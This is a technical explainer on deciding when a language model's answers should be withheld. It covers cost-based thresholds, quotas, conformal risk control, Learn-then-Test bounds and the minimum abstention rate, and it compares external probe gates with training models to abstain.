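With C = 100 and c = 5, the gate should withhold any answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to C, so C = 1,000 and c = 50 give the same result. The value of c includes all the consequences of withholding, such as the user's wait, the reviewer's time and the reviewer's mistakes.

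Suppose an answer has a true 10% risk of being wrong but the probe estimates 3%. The gate delivers it at an expected loss of 10, when withholding it would have meant a loss of 5. Over 1,000 such answers, the expected loss is 10,000 instead of 5,000, while the probe's estimates predict only 3,000. The opposite mistake, estimating 10% when the true risk is 3%, adds only 2 per answer. In general, underestimating a risk can add up to C − c = 95 to the expected loss on a single answer, while overestimating it can add at most c = 5.

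Given this lopsidedness, unreliable probabilities may justify a lower threshold, but only if they can be off in either direction by more than the threshold itself. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) examines when the best threshold changes, and a simple case shows how this works. Suppose the true risk may be up to two percentage points above or below the reported one, and the aim is to keep the worst possible loss small. The threshold stays at 5%, because an answer reported at 5% might have a true risk of 7% or 3%, and the wrong decision loses 2 in either case. If the margin is seven points, the threshold falls to 3%. The true risk can't be below zero, so an answer reported at 3% has a true risk between zero and 10%. Delivering it loses 5 if the true risk is 10%, and withholding it loses 5 if the true risk is zero.

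Alkiek and colleagues write their policy's objective in these terms, with the penalty for each deferral set at a fixed fraction of the penalty for a wrong answer. But they didn't derive the deferral threshold from that fraction. They reused the cut-off that decides whether to try a more expensive way of answering, which they had searched for between 0.3 and 0.7. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a threshold in that range makes sense only if a deferral is 30% to 70% as bad as a wrong answer. That seems a high penalty for asking a clinician to look at a medical question.

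### Quotas and error targets

Often nobody can quantify how bad a wrong answer would be, but a hospital may know that its reviewers can handle 100 of every 1,000 cases. The gate can then set the threshold at the 90th percentile of recent scores. This method needs no labels and works with any score that ranks cases well, even if it isn't calibrated. However, it doesn't control how many errors get through, since reviewers receive about 100 cases whether 20 or 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

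Another approach is to set a target error rate for delivered answers, such as 5%. The builder sorts the labelled calibration answers by error score and picks the highest threshold at which no more than 5% of the answers below it are wrong. Again only the ranking matters, but this method does need labels, and many of them. If 20 of 400 delivered answers are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, so a guarantee requires a safety margin.

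The methods can lead to quite different decisions. Imagine 1,000 answers, of which 500 have a 1% risk of being wrong, 300 a 4% risk and 200 a 12% risk. With C = 100 and c = 5, the expected results are:

| Rule | Withheld | Delivered error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold above a 5% risk | 200 | 2.1% | 2,700 |
| Withhold the riskiest 10% | 100 | 3.2% | 3,400 |
| Keep the delivered error rate at or below 5% | 0 | 4.1% | 4,100 |

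A 5% target differs from a 5% threshold. Delivering every answer meets the target because the 500 very safe answers offset the 200 risky ones, even though delivering each risky answer incurs a loss of 12, compared with 5 for withholding it.

The cost rule performs best here because the probabilities are accurate. If the probe estimated every risk at a third of its true value, the 12% group would score 4%, below the threshold. The cost rule would then deliver everything and its total would rise to 4,100, while the other two rules' decisions would stay the same.

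Instead of using any of the three rules, some researchers try a range of thresholds on labelled questions and keep the best one. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) does this for its baselines with every value from 0.01 to 0.99, and Luo, Dahan and Zhu chose a threshold of 0.6 the same way. Picking the best threshold still requires deciding how bad it is to deliver a wrong answer compared with withholding a right one. If the two are equally bad, an answer should be withheld only when its chance of being wrong is above 50%.

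A threshold on a raw score can also be specific to the inputs used to set it. Mishra and colleagues rewrote the same medical questions in four styles and, for each style, found the cut-off on the probe's correctness score that best separated right from wrong answers. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, it was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for a patient's wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial English. They chose each cut-off on the same 200 test cases they used to evaluate it, so some of the spread is noise, but a threshold set on textbook questions would need new labels before it could handle clinical notes.

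### When errors are rare

The example gate from earlier withholds 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When 200 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, it withholds 140 wrong answers and 80 right ones. If only 20 are wrong, it withholds 14 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so most of the answers it withholds are right.

| | 200 wrong answers | 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withheld | 140 | 14 |
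| Right answers withheld | 80 | 98 |
| Share of withheld answers that are wrong | 63.6% | 12.5% |
| Delivered error rate | 7.7% | 0.7% |

Seven of every eight withheld answers are now right, although the gate is the same and its AUROC is still 0.80. The gate withholds 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, so the odds that a withheld answer is wrong are seven times the odds for all answers. Overall odds of 1 to 4 become 7 to 4 among withheld answers, but overall odds of 1 to 49 become only 1 to 7.

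A gate with this many false alarms may still be worth running. If each delivered error counts as a loss of C = 100 and each withheld answer as a loss of c = 5, delivering everything gives a total loss of 2,000. With the gate, six delivered errors add 600 and the 112 withheld answers add 560, for a total of 1,160. A gate reduces the total loss whenever more than c/C of the withheld answers are wrong. With C still at 100, this gate would do worse than delivering everything if c were above 12.5.

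Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a gate for a much rarer event. VERS shortens a model's reasoning by steering it away from doubting itself, typically in paragraphs that begin with a word like "Wait". Most of these checks achieve nothing. In 1,000 attempts at maths problems, only 1.8% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. To protect those few, Vitenko trained a probe to predict at each paragraph break whether a useful check was about to start. When the probe fired, the gate switched off the steering at that break and the next three. (The probe therefore predicts useful checks and not wrong answers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

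Of 150,501 paragraph breaks, 769 (about 0.5%) came just before a useful check. The probe had an AUROC of 0.84, and Vitenko set its threshold by quota, so that it fired at the 10% of breaks with the highest scores. It caught 36.6% of the useful checks, while random firing would catch 10%. Per 10,000 breaks, the probe would raise 1,000 alarms and catch about 19 of about 51 useful checks. Vitenko didn't measure the share of alarms that were false, but it works out to about 98% from these figures. Even with a perfect ranking, about 95% of alarms would be false, because the quota allows about twenty times as many alarms as there are useful checks.

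The quota didn't quite hold in use either, as the probe fired at 12.1% of breaks once the steering was on. On 400 hard maths problems, Vitenko compared the gate with switching the steering off at random for about the same share of breaks. The gate preserved twice as many useful checks per attempt (0.48 against 0.24), but also more redundant ones (7.6 against 2.9). Accuracy was 86.75% with the gate and 87.75% with random switching, a difference within noise. The gate saved fewer tokens than random switching (20.1% against 29.5%).

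## Statistical guarantees on the error rate of delivered answers

A threshold may meet its target error rate on the calibration set by chance. If the true error rate were 12%, more than a fifth of samples of 200 delivered answers would still have an error rate of 10% or less. Searching for a threshold makes this problem worse, because a builder who tries 200 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that meets a 10% target will tend to pick one whose error rate on the calibration set is lower than its true rate.

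*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on held-out data and claims no formal guarantee. The two main alternatives, conformal risk control and Learn-then-Test, allow for the possibility that a threshold does well on the calibration set by luck, so they require a result there that is better than the target. Neither method assumes anything about the model or the score, so the score can come from a probe or from token probabilities. The guarantee holds even if the score predicts errors poorly, but the system will have to withhold more answers to meet it.

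Both methods assume that the calibration and deployment cases come from the same source in the same way. Conformal risk control needs them to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Learn-then-Test needs independent draws from one distribution, which is slightly stronger. Fifty rewordings of one question don't count as fifty cases, so *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats each family of problems as a single case. The builder also has to fix the score before calibrating the threshold, so the labels used to train the probe or fit its Platt scaling can't also be used to certify the threshold. The guarantee no longer holds if the questions change after deployment.

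### Two ways to count errors

In the opening example, the 60 delivered errors were 6% of all questions but 7.7% of delivered answers. The difference is small at high coverage but grows as coverage falls. If a gate delivers 100 of 1,000 answers and half of those are wrong, the delivered errors are 50% of delivered answers but only 5% of all questions.

Conformal risk control limits errors as a share of all questions. Learn-then-Test is more general, and in gating it is mainly used to limit the error rate among delivered answers. The two methods' guarantees also differ in strength.

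| | Conformal risk control | Learn-then-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Errors as a share of | all questions | delivered answers |
| In the opening example | 6% | 7.7% |
| The guarantee holds | on average over possible calibration sets | with a chosen confidence, such as 90%, for the threshold in use |

A hospital can use the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer to estimate how many of its patients will be given one. But a doctor reading a delivered answer needs the delivered error rate to judge how likely that answer is to be wrong.

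### Conformal risk control

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. It produces sets of candidate answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended it to any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. A loss that is 1 when the gate delivers a wrong answer and 0 otherwise meets these conditions, because tightening the threshold can block wrong answers but never adds new ones.

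With n calibration questions, k delivered errors among them and a target a, the rule picks the loosest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a

The added 1 counts the next question as a delivered error. In the opening example this gives 61/1,001, or 6.09%, so the gate narrowly misses a 6% target.

Chen and Li work through a case with 300 calibration problems and a target of 6.5%. The gate may let through at most 18 calibration errors, because 19/301 is 6.3% and 20/301 is 6.6%. The threshold is the error score of the 19th wrong calibration answer, counting up from the lowest score, and the gate delivers only answers that score below it. A new wrong answer is therefore delivered only if its score is among the 19 lowest when ranked with the wrong calibration answers. Each of the 301 problems is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new answer is both wrong and delivered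 is at most 19/301.

A builder has only one calibration set, so the share of delivered errors may differ from the average over possible sets. Chen and Li checked 36 combinations of model, token limit and target on maths problems, and the share of delivered errors in the test set met the target in 28 of them. When they redrew the calibration and test sets 2,000 times for a code-writing model, the share averaged 6.3%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from the limited size of the test sets.

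Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, were early to use this rule to decide when a language model should abstain. They had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question, sampled ten more answers, asked the model how many of the ten agreed with the first, and used its estimate as the confidence score. On a set of puzzles about people's schedules, with a 10% target and 3,200 calibration questions, the rule withheld 11.7% of answers and delivered errors on 8.2% of questions. With the answer's log-probability as the score, it delivered errors on nearly the same share of questions (8.4%) but withheld 21.9% of answers.

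The baseline was the loosest threshold with an observed error share of 10% or less, without the 1 that the corrected rule adds. Using log-probability and ten calibration questions, the baseline averaged 11.0% errors on test questions, compared with 9.2% for the corrected rule. With hundreds of calibration questions, the correction made little difference.

Grading is a bigger worry, because the guarantee covers only what the grader counts as an error. Gemini itself graded its long answers against the answer key. From 100 examples checked by hand, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues estimated that the true error share could exceed the measured one by up to five percentage points, half of the 10% target.

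Chen and Li's results show that the choice of denominator can matter a lot. They studied models that must answer within a fixed number of tokens and often run out before they finish. On one set of maths problems, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, forcing an 8-billion-parameter model to answer in time raised its right answers from 7.6% to 28.6% of problems and its wrong answers from 0.4% to 10.6%. Chen and Li then trained the model to finish more problems within the limit and added a gate. The gate scores each written answer by the average negative log-probability of the least likely tenth of its tokens. This needs one attempt per problem, whereas Abbasi-Yadkori's tests used eleven answers per question.

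On Omni-MATH, a harder set, the gate cut wrong answers from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%, below the 6.5% target. It also cut right answers from 29.3% to 16.7%, so about 26% of the answers it delivered were wrong. Conformal risk control still worked as intended, because the target applied to wrong answers as a share of all problems rather than of delivered answers.

### Extending the average guarantee to delivered answers

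The same rule doesn't work for the delivered error rate, because that rate can rise as a gate gets stricter. If a gate delivers ten answers with one error and then withholds a correct one, the rate rises from 10% to 11.1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for losses that can rise in this way, the rule can miss its target by almost any amount. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues raise a related objection to the binary search that Geifman and El-Yaniv used in 2017 to set a threshold for image recognition. The search may fail to find a threshold that meets the target when the error rate can go up and down as the threshold rises.

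Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, tried to get around this by replacing the rate with a sum. With a 10% target, each delivered right answer adds −0.1 to the sum and each delivered wrong answer adds 0.9. The delivered error rate meets the target when the average contribution is zero or less. Their rule takes the loosest threshold at which the sum over the calibration set is −1 or lower, which amounts to requiring

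k + 1 ≤ a × (number of delivered answers)

The rule accepts one error in 20 delivered answers, which is much more lenient than the tests in Learn-then-Test. In the experiments, it delivered more correct answers than those tests while keeping errors below the target.

However, the theorem behind the rule is false. As the threshold loosens, the sum falls with each right answer and rises with each wrong one, and the rule takes the last point at which the sum drops to −1, which may happen by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026), written by some of the same researchers, gives a counterexample in which the delivered error rate exceeds the target.

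Their repair starts from a threshold that is known to be safe, usually from a separate set of labelled answers, and searches only a short distance beyond it. That distance depends on the margin, which is coverage multiplied by the gap between the target and delivered error rates. Suppose the starting threshold delivers 40% of answers, 5% of them wrong, and the target is 10%. The margin is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. With 1,000 calibration answers, their formula lets the search extend by only 20 answers, or two percentage points of coverage. If the margin is too small to certify, the gate withholds every answer.

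The repair builds on *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), which shows that a rule can still control the error rate if adding one more case to the calibration set has a small enough effect on its decisions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee that holds only in the limit of a large calibration set.

### Certifying a threshold with Learn-then-Test

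In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) test, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the error rate of delivered answers is above the target. If as few errors as were observed would be very unlikely under this hypothesis, the builder rejects it and certifies the threshold. Equivalently, the builder can compute an upper bound on the true error rate and check that it is no higher than the target.

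The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses it in this form, where r is the observed error rate among n delivered answers and δ is the permitted chance of failure:

upper bound = r + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

(Despite the title, Kotte's procedure is a version of Learn-then-Test and bounds the delivered error rate.)

For 90% confidence, δ is 0.1 and ln(2/δ) is about 3. Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the gate's observed error rate is 4% on 500 delivered answers. The upper bound is then 4% + √(3/1,000), or about 9.5%, so the threshold passes. With only 200 delivered answers, the bound rises to 4% + √(3/400), or about 12.7%, and the threshold fails. At this observed error rate, the gate needs at least 417 delivered answers to pass. Only delivered answers count, so at 20% coverage this requires labelling more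 than 2,000 questions.

Hoeffding's inequality is often needlessly strict for answers that are either right or wrong, because it allows for any amount of variation between 0 and 1, and there is little variation when the error rate is 4%. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance. The exact binomial bound is the true error rate at which there would be only a 10% chance of seeing as few errors as were observed.

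| Upper bound at 90% confidence | 20 wrong of 500 | 8 wrong of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 9.5% | 12.7% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Exact binomial | 5.4% | 6.4% |

The smaller sample passes easily under the exact bound, because if the true error rate were 10%, the chance of eight or fewer errors in 200 answers would be about 0.14%. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the exact test when they applied Learn-then-Test to image classification with abstention. In the opening example, with 60 errors in 780 delivered answers, the Hoeffding bound is 12.1%, so the gate fails a 10% target that it meets comfortably under the exact test.

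### Scanning the thresholds

If each test has a 10% chance of certifying an unsafe threshold by luck, testing 200 thresholds makes at least one such mistake much more likely. One remedy is to divide the 10% among the tests, leaving 0.05% for each. The Hoeffding bound for 20 errors in 500 answers then rises from 9.5% to 13.1%. Even with the exact test and only ten thresholds, Chen and Li calculate that a gate needs 44 delivered answers without an error to certify a 10% target. With only one threshold, it would need 22.

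Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids this penalty. The builder starts with the strictest threshold and moves to looser ones, testing each at the full 10% level. The builder stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

To see why this is valid, let T be the first unsafe threshold in the order. The scan can't reach any other unsafe threshold without first certifying T, and the test at T wrongly certifies it at most 10% of the time. The chance of certifying any unsafe threshold is therefore at most 10%, however long the list. The scan must stop at the first failure, because otherwise each later unsafe threshold could also pass by luck. The builder must also choose the order before looking at the labels, but the error rate doesn't have to rise steadily along the scan.

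The drawback is that one early failure ends the scan, and the strictest thresholds, which are tested first, deliver the fewest answers. Kotte's scan starts at the strictest grid threshold that delivers at least 20 calibration answers. With exactly 20, the Hoeffding margin alone is 27 percentage points, so the scan would stop immediately even if all 20 were right. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points along the order and splitting the 10% among them. Starting at a threshold that delivers a few hundred answers would also help, provided the builder picks it without using the labels.

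### The least a gate must withhold

No bound or score can avoid withholding answers when the model makes more errors than the target allows. Let m be the base error rate, a the target for delivered answers and c the coverage. The model's errors are either among the delivered answers or among the withheld ones. Errors among delivered answers can make up at most ac of all answers. Errors among withheld answers can make up at most 1 − c, which happens if every withheld answer is wrong. So

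m ≤ ac + (1 − c)

and rearranging gives

share withheld = 1 − c ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a)

Kotte's example is a 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names of people, places and organisations in news text, with a base error rate of 24%. For a 10% target, the gate must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. In 1,000 answers with 240 errors, a perfect gate would withhold 156 wrong answers and deliver 844, of which 84 would be wrong. Withholding 140 isn't enough, because removing errors also shrinks the number of delivered answers. (It would be enough if the target were 10% of all questions, for which the floor is simply m − a.)

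In practice, gates withhold more than the floor because they also withhold some right answers. The gate in the opening example withheld 22% of answers to reduce the error rate from 20% to 7.7%. The floor for that reduction is 13.3%, and imperfect ranking accounts for the other 8.7 percentage points. A better probe can reduce that excess, but lowering the floor requires a more accurate model or a looser target.

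The floor is easy to compute from a labelled sample before anyone builds a gate. For a 10% target, Kotte's averages over five models give a floor of 37.9% on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and 78.2% on the harder questions in NQ-Open. When the task was to extract fields from text into JSON, a structured data format, the base error rate was 3.3%, below the target, so the floor was zero.

### How often certification succeeds

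Kotte tried to certify 716 configurations, each combining a model, data set, score and target. They covered six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight data sets, six scores and targets of up to 20%. The scores came from token probabilities or from agreement among repeated samples, not from probes. The betting test in the table simulates bets that answers are right and certifies a threshold if the winnings reach ten times the stake.

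| Bound | Certified, of 716 | Among the 88 with low variance | Among the other 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 47 | 4 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 65 | 7 |
| Betting test | 80 (11.2%) | 72 | 8 |

None of these certified gates exceeded its target error rate on the test data. Across five random splits of the data, each of the three bounds had one violation, out of 261, 361 and 409 certified gates respectively. These rates are far below the permitted 10%, so the bounds were probably stricter than necessary. A tighter bound from the Learn-then-Test paper had six violations in 479 gates, which is still only 1.3%.

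But nearly all the successes were in the low-variance group. JSON extraction was the only task with average variance that low, and the models were already accurate enough on it to deliver every answer, so certification mostly succeeded where there was little need for a gate. Even with a target error rate of 40%, the Hoeffding bound certified only 57 of 179 combinations of model, data set and score.

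The abstention floor, which Kotte considers the main cause of the failures, can't fully explain them. With a floor of 37.9% on TriviaQA, a score that ranked answers perfectly would still allow 62% of them to be delivered. If no threshold passes, either the score didn't isolate a large enough group of mostly right answers or the scan stopped too early. The scores were often weak. Outside JSON extraction, the AUROC of the token-margin score, which measures how far the likeliest token is ahead of the runner-up, was between 0.49 and 0.62. Agreement among samples did better, at 0.60 to 0.82. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence about what a good probe could certify. Combining the scores, though, raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on average and certified nothing that a single score had not.

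Chen and Li also tried to certify the error rate among delivered answers, with targets of up to 30%. They obtained certificates in 49 of 72 cases on the maths problems they had used to develop their method, but in three of 72 on Omni-MATH, all at the 30% target. The gate that kept wrong answers within its target of 6.5% of all Omni-MATH problems delivered answers to only about 22% of them. At that rate, 300 calibration problems leave fewer than 70 delivered answers to test, and roughly a quarter of those would be wrong.

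## Gating outside the model compared with training the model to abstain

A gate leaves the model unchanged and withholds some of its answers. The alternative is to train the model to write "I don't know" itself. The trained model needs no probe, calibration set or threshold, but its operator can no longer easily adjust how often it answers.

### How a model learns to abstain

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model every training question once and compared its answers with the answer key. In the training data, they added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model had answered correctly, and "I am unsure" if it had not. They then fine-tuned the model on this text, so it learned to follow each answer with one of the two phrases. A system can treat "I am unsure" as an abstention. One weakness is that the labels describe what the model knew before fine-tuning,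 but fine-tuning changes the model.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several answers to each question, and a grader gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Training compares each reward with the average for its group, so TruthRL's rewards encourage abstaining exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. In a group of one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely. In a group of one abstention and one right answer, the average is +0.5, so training discourages abstaining. If everything except a right answer earned −1, the abstention and the wrong answer in the first group would tie, and the model would learn nothing from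 them.

The rewards therefore imply a threshold, just as the penalties for wrong and withheld answers do for a gate. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Raising the abstention reward to +0.5 moves the break-even point to 75%, and lowering it to −0.5 moves it to 25%. Changing this threshold requires another training run, whereas a gate's threshold is a single number that can be changed directly.

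### Why coverage is hard to change

On a given set of questions, an abstention-trained model has one coverage and one delivered error rate, whereas a gate has a whole risk-coverage curve. Retraining with a different abstention reward usually changed coverage little in experiments by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind R-Tuning). They tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 with three models on three sets of questions, and coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, coverage was 38.2% at the lowest reward and 45.5% at the highest, although a higher reward for abstaining should lower coverage.

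Wei and colleagues found that coverage changed more consistently with the same three rewards. On CRAG, a factual benchmark where the model could consult retrieved documents, coverage fell from 84.6% to 76.0% and then 66.3% as the abstention reward rose. Developers can therefore sometimes use the reward to roughly control coverage, but they can't rely on it.

Prompting also gives some control over when a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B abstained more often when the prompt stated a higher confidence threshold. The adjustment was imperfect, since a one-percentage-point increase in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold.

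At worst, training a model to abstain can produce one that hardly answers at all. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. Let s be the probability that the model answers. Training adjusts an internal score that determines s, and the reward's effect on that score is proportional to s(1 − s), which is close to zero once the model nearly always abstains. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should counteract the change, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. At s = 0.001, both effects are about 250 times weaker than at s = 0.5. If answering everything loses points on average, and the same few parameters control whether the model answers each question, training on the hard questions also lowers the answer rate on the easy ones, and it stays low.

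Che and colleagues reproduced this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family and a mix of training questions designed so that the model would lose points on average. On 500 held-out questions from the easier group, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. TruthRL reduced errors without such a collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest that models may not lose points on average on its training data.

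In *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), fixed rewards led one model to abstain too much and another too little. On maths problems, when the reward for abstaining was at least half the reward for a right answer, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B moved towards abstaining on everything in training. Qwen3-8B, which is far better at maths, hardly ever abstained. The paper's method, also called UCPO, compares right and wrong answers only with each other and sets the incentive to abstain separately. The incentive grows when errors are common relative to abstentions, and shrinks when the model abstains on questions it can often answer. With this method, Llama abstained on 39% of the maths test questions. The adjustment makes either extreme less likely, but each training run still produces a single coverage.

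### Comparing methods at equal coverage

Wei and colleagues' main measure is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, and a model can greatly improve this score by abstaining more often. On MuSiQue, a set of hard multi-step questions, TruthRL raised the score of a Qwen model without retrieval from −68.8 to −1.7, while coverage fell from 84.6% to 8.9%. Randomly withholding the original model's answers to reach the same coverage would have raised the score to about −7, and never answering would have raised it to zero.

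Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at matched coverage. They count how many questions the abstention-trained model answers, then set the gate's threshold so that it lets through the same number of answers. With coverage fixed, the error rate among delivered answers can be lower only if the model answers better or the system chooses better which answers to withhold.

The split between the two is exact. Start with the original model answering every question. Then

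wrong answers delivered = original wrong answers − (wrong answers corrected − right answers spoiled) − original wrong answers withheld

With b for the base error rate and c for coverage, dividing by the number of delivered answers gives

delivered error rate = b/c − A − W(1 − c)/c

A is the net number of corrected answers as a share of delivered answers. W is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. The gate in the opening example has b = 20%, c = 78%, A = 0 and W = 140/220, so the error rate among delivered answers is 25.6% − 17.9% = 7.7%. If training had also corrected a net 20 answers while the gate still withheld 140 of the original errors, 40 of the 780 delivered answers would be wrong, or 5.1%.

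Zhang and colleagues used this formula to compare TruthRL with gates on the original models, averaging over the nine combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Withheld questions the original model got wrong (W) | Net corrections per 100 delivered answers (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on token probabilities | 59.5% | 0 |
| Gate on the model's estimate that its answer is true | 74.8% | 0 |
| Gate on semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
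| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1 |

TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, as it was no better than the best of these gates at choosing what to withhold. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, at 72.7% coverage, 16.2% of the answers TruthRL delivered were wrong, compared with 22.1% for the semantic-entropy gate. Its better answers lowered the error rate by 6.1 points, while its slightly worse choices about what to withhold raised it by 0.2.

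W is based on the original model's answer to each withheld question. The model trained with TruthRL doesn't answer those questions, so the comparison can't show how many it would have got right.

### Training for accuracy and then adding a gate

If the advantage lies in better answers, ordinary accuracy training should provide it. Zhang and colleagues combined accuracy training with a separate selection step, a method they call TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They first trained each model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then fitted a probe to the trained model's hidden state at the end of its answer and used a threshold on the probe's score to decide which answers to deliver.

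The three methods that train the model to abstain were R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO. All were trained from the same starting models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B) on the same questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, without retrieval. The table gives average delivered error rates at each method's coverage. The TruthRL row is an average over its three abstention rewards.

| Rival | Rival's error rate | Probe on the original model | TAPS with a probe |
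|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS's average delivered error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than a probe on the original model, which had no accuracy training. UCPO may have been at a slight disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers per question in training, while Zeng and colleagues used eight in their main experiments.

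The evidence that TAPS has a lower error rate than TruthRL rests on one model, Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three built as a reasoning model. TAPS won all nine comparisons on that model, by an average of about five points. On the other two models it won eight of 18, and its average error rate was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. That makes 17 wins in 27 comparisons, which are not independent because they reuse the same nine combinations with three abstention rewards. The evidence that TAPS gives control over coverage is stronger, because a single trained model can be run at any coverage.

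### Refitting the probe after each model update

Accuracy training lowered the delivered error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons between the trained and original models using the same kind of gate. But it often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama. On TriviaQA, at 73.9% coverage, Llama's delivered error rate with a semantic-entropy gate rose from 7.1% to 9.7% after accuracy training, even though its accuracy without a gate had improved. With a probe refitted to the trained model, the rate fell from 8.2% to 6.0%.

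A likely reason is that rewarding accuracy alone does not encourage a model to express uncertainty. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on maths problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and cut the variance from 0.006 to about 0.001. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, and then asked it how confident it was in its answers. It was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 0.37, which implies that it stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50.

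Fitting a new probe after training doesn't always produce a good error predictor. Damani and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the trained model's final layer, and its AUROC was only 0.55, compared with 0.72 for the probability of the answer's tokens. They didn't report a probe on the model before training, so information about errors may have been hard to read from that layer all along. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) fitted new probes after fine-tuning that changed few parameters. The probes detected errors better than before on TriviaQA and worse on NQ-Open.

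None of these experiments shows what happens to an old probe that stays in place. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared leaving a probe unchanged with refitting it during reinforcement learning, though the probe identified which item a prompt had paired with a given name, not whether an answer was wrong. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 with the unchanged probe and to 0.792 with the refitted one, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Some updates may reduce probe accuracy less, since *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a base model can still work on a successor trained on another model's reasoning.

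An operator can't tell whether an old probe still works without graded answers from the new model. Refitting a logistic regression on those answers takes very little compute, so it makes sense to refit after every update. The operator can reuse the old questions and answer keys but needs new labels, because the new model gets different questions wrong. The calibration and threshold also need redoing. For teams that no longer have their labelled data, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) studies how to move a probe to a new model using only unlabelled text.

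### Where abstention training has the edge

A model trained to abstain doesn't need a separate probe, so its operators have no probe to maintain and don't need access to hidden states. It can also abstain without first generating an answer for a gate to discard.

Training a model to abstain can also improve its answers. On CRAG with retrieval, TruthRL raised the share of questions Llama answered correctly from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut the share it answered wrongly from 43.5% to 19.4%. Training for accuracy alone produced even more correct answers (60.3%), but the model almost never abstained and got 39.5% wrong, so it would need an external gate.

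The benefits of TruthRL training also carried over to a very different task, grade-school maths. After TruthRL training on CRAG, Llama abstained on only 2.7% of the maths problems and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than the 83.0% before training. After R-Tuning on the same CRAG questions, it abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems.

A developer can also put a gate on top of an abstention-trained model. Zhang and colleagues did this with TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, and at low coverage the combination sometimes beat TAPS on Natural Questions and PopQA. However, the gate can only withhold more answers, so it can't recover one that the model never wrote.

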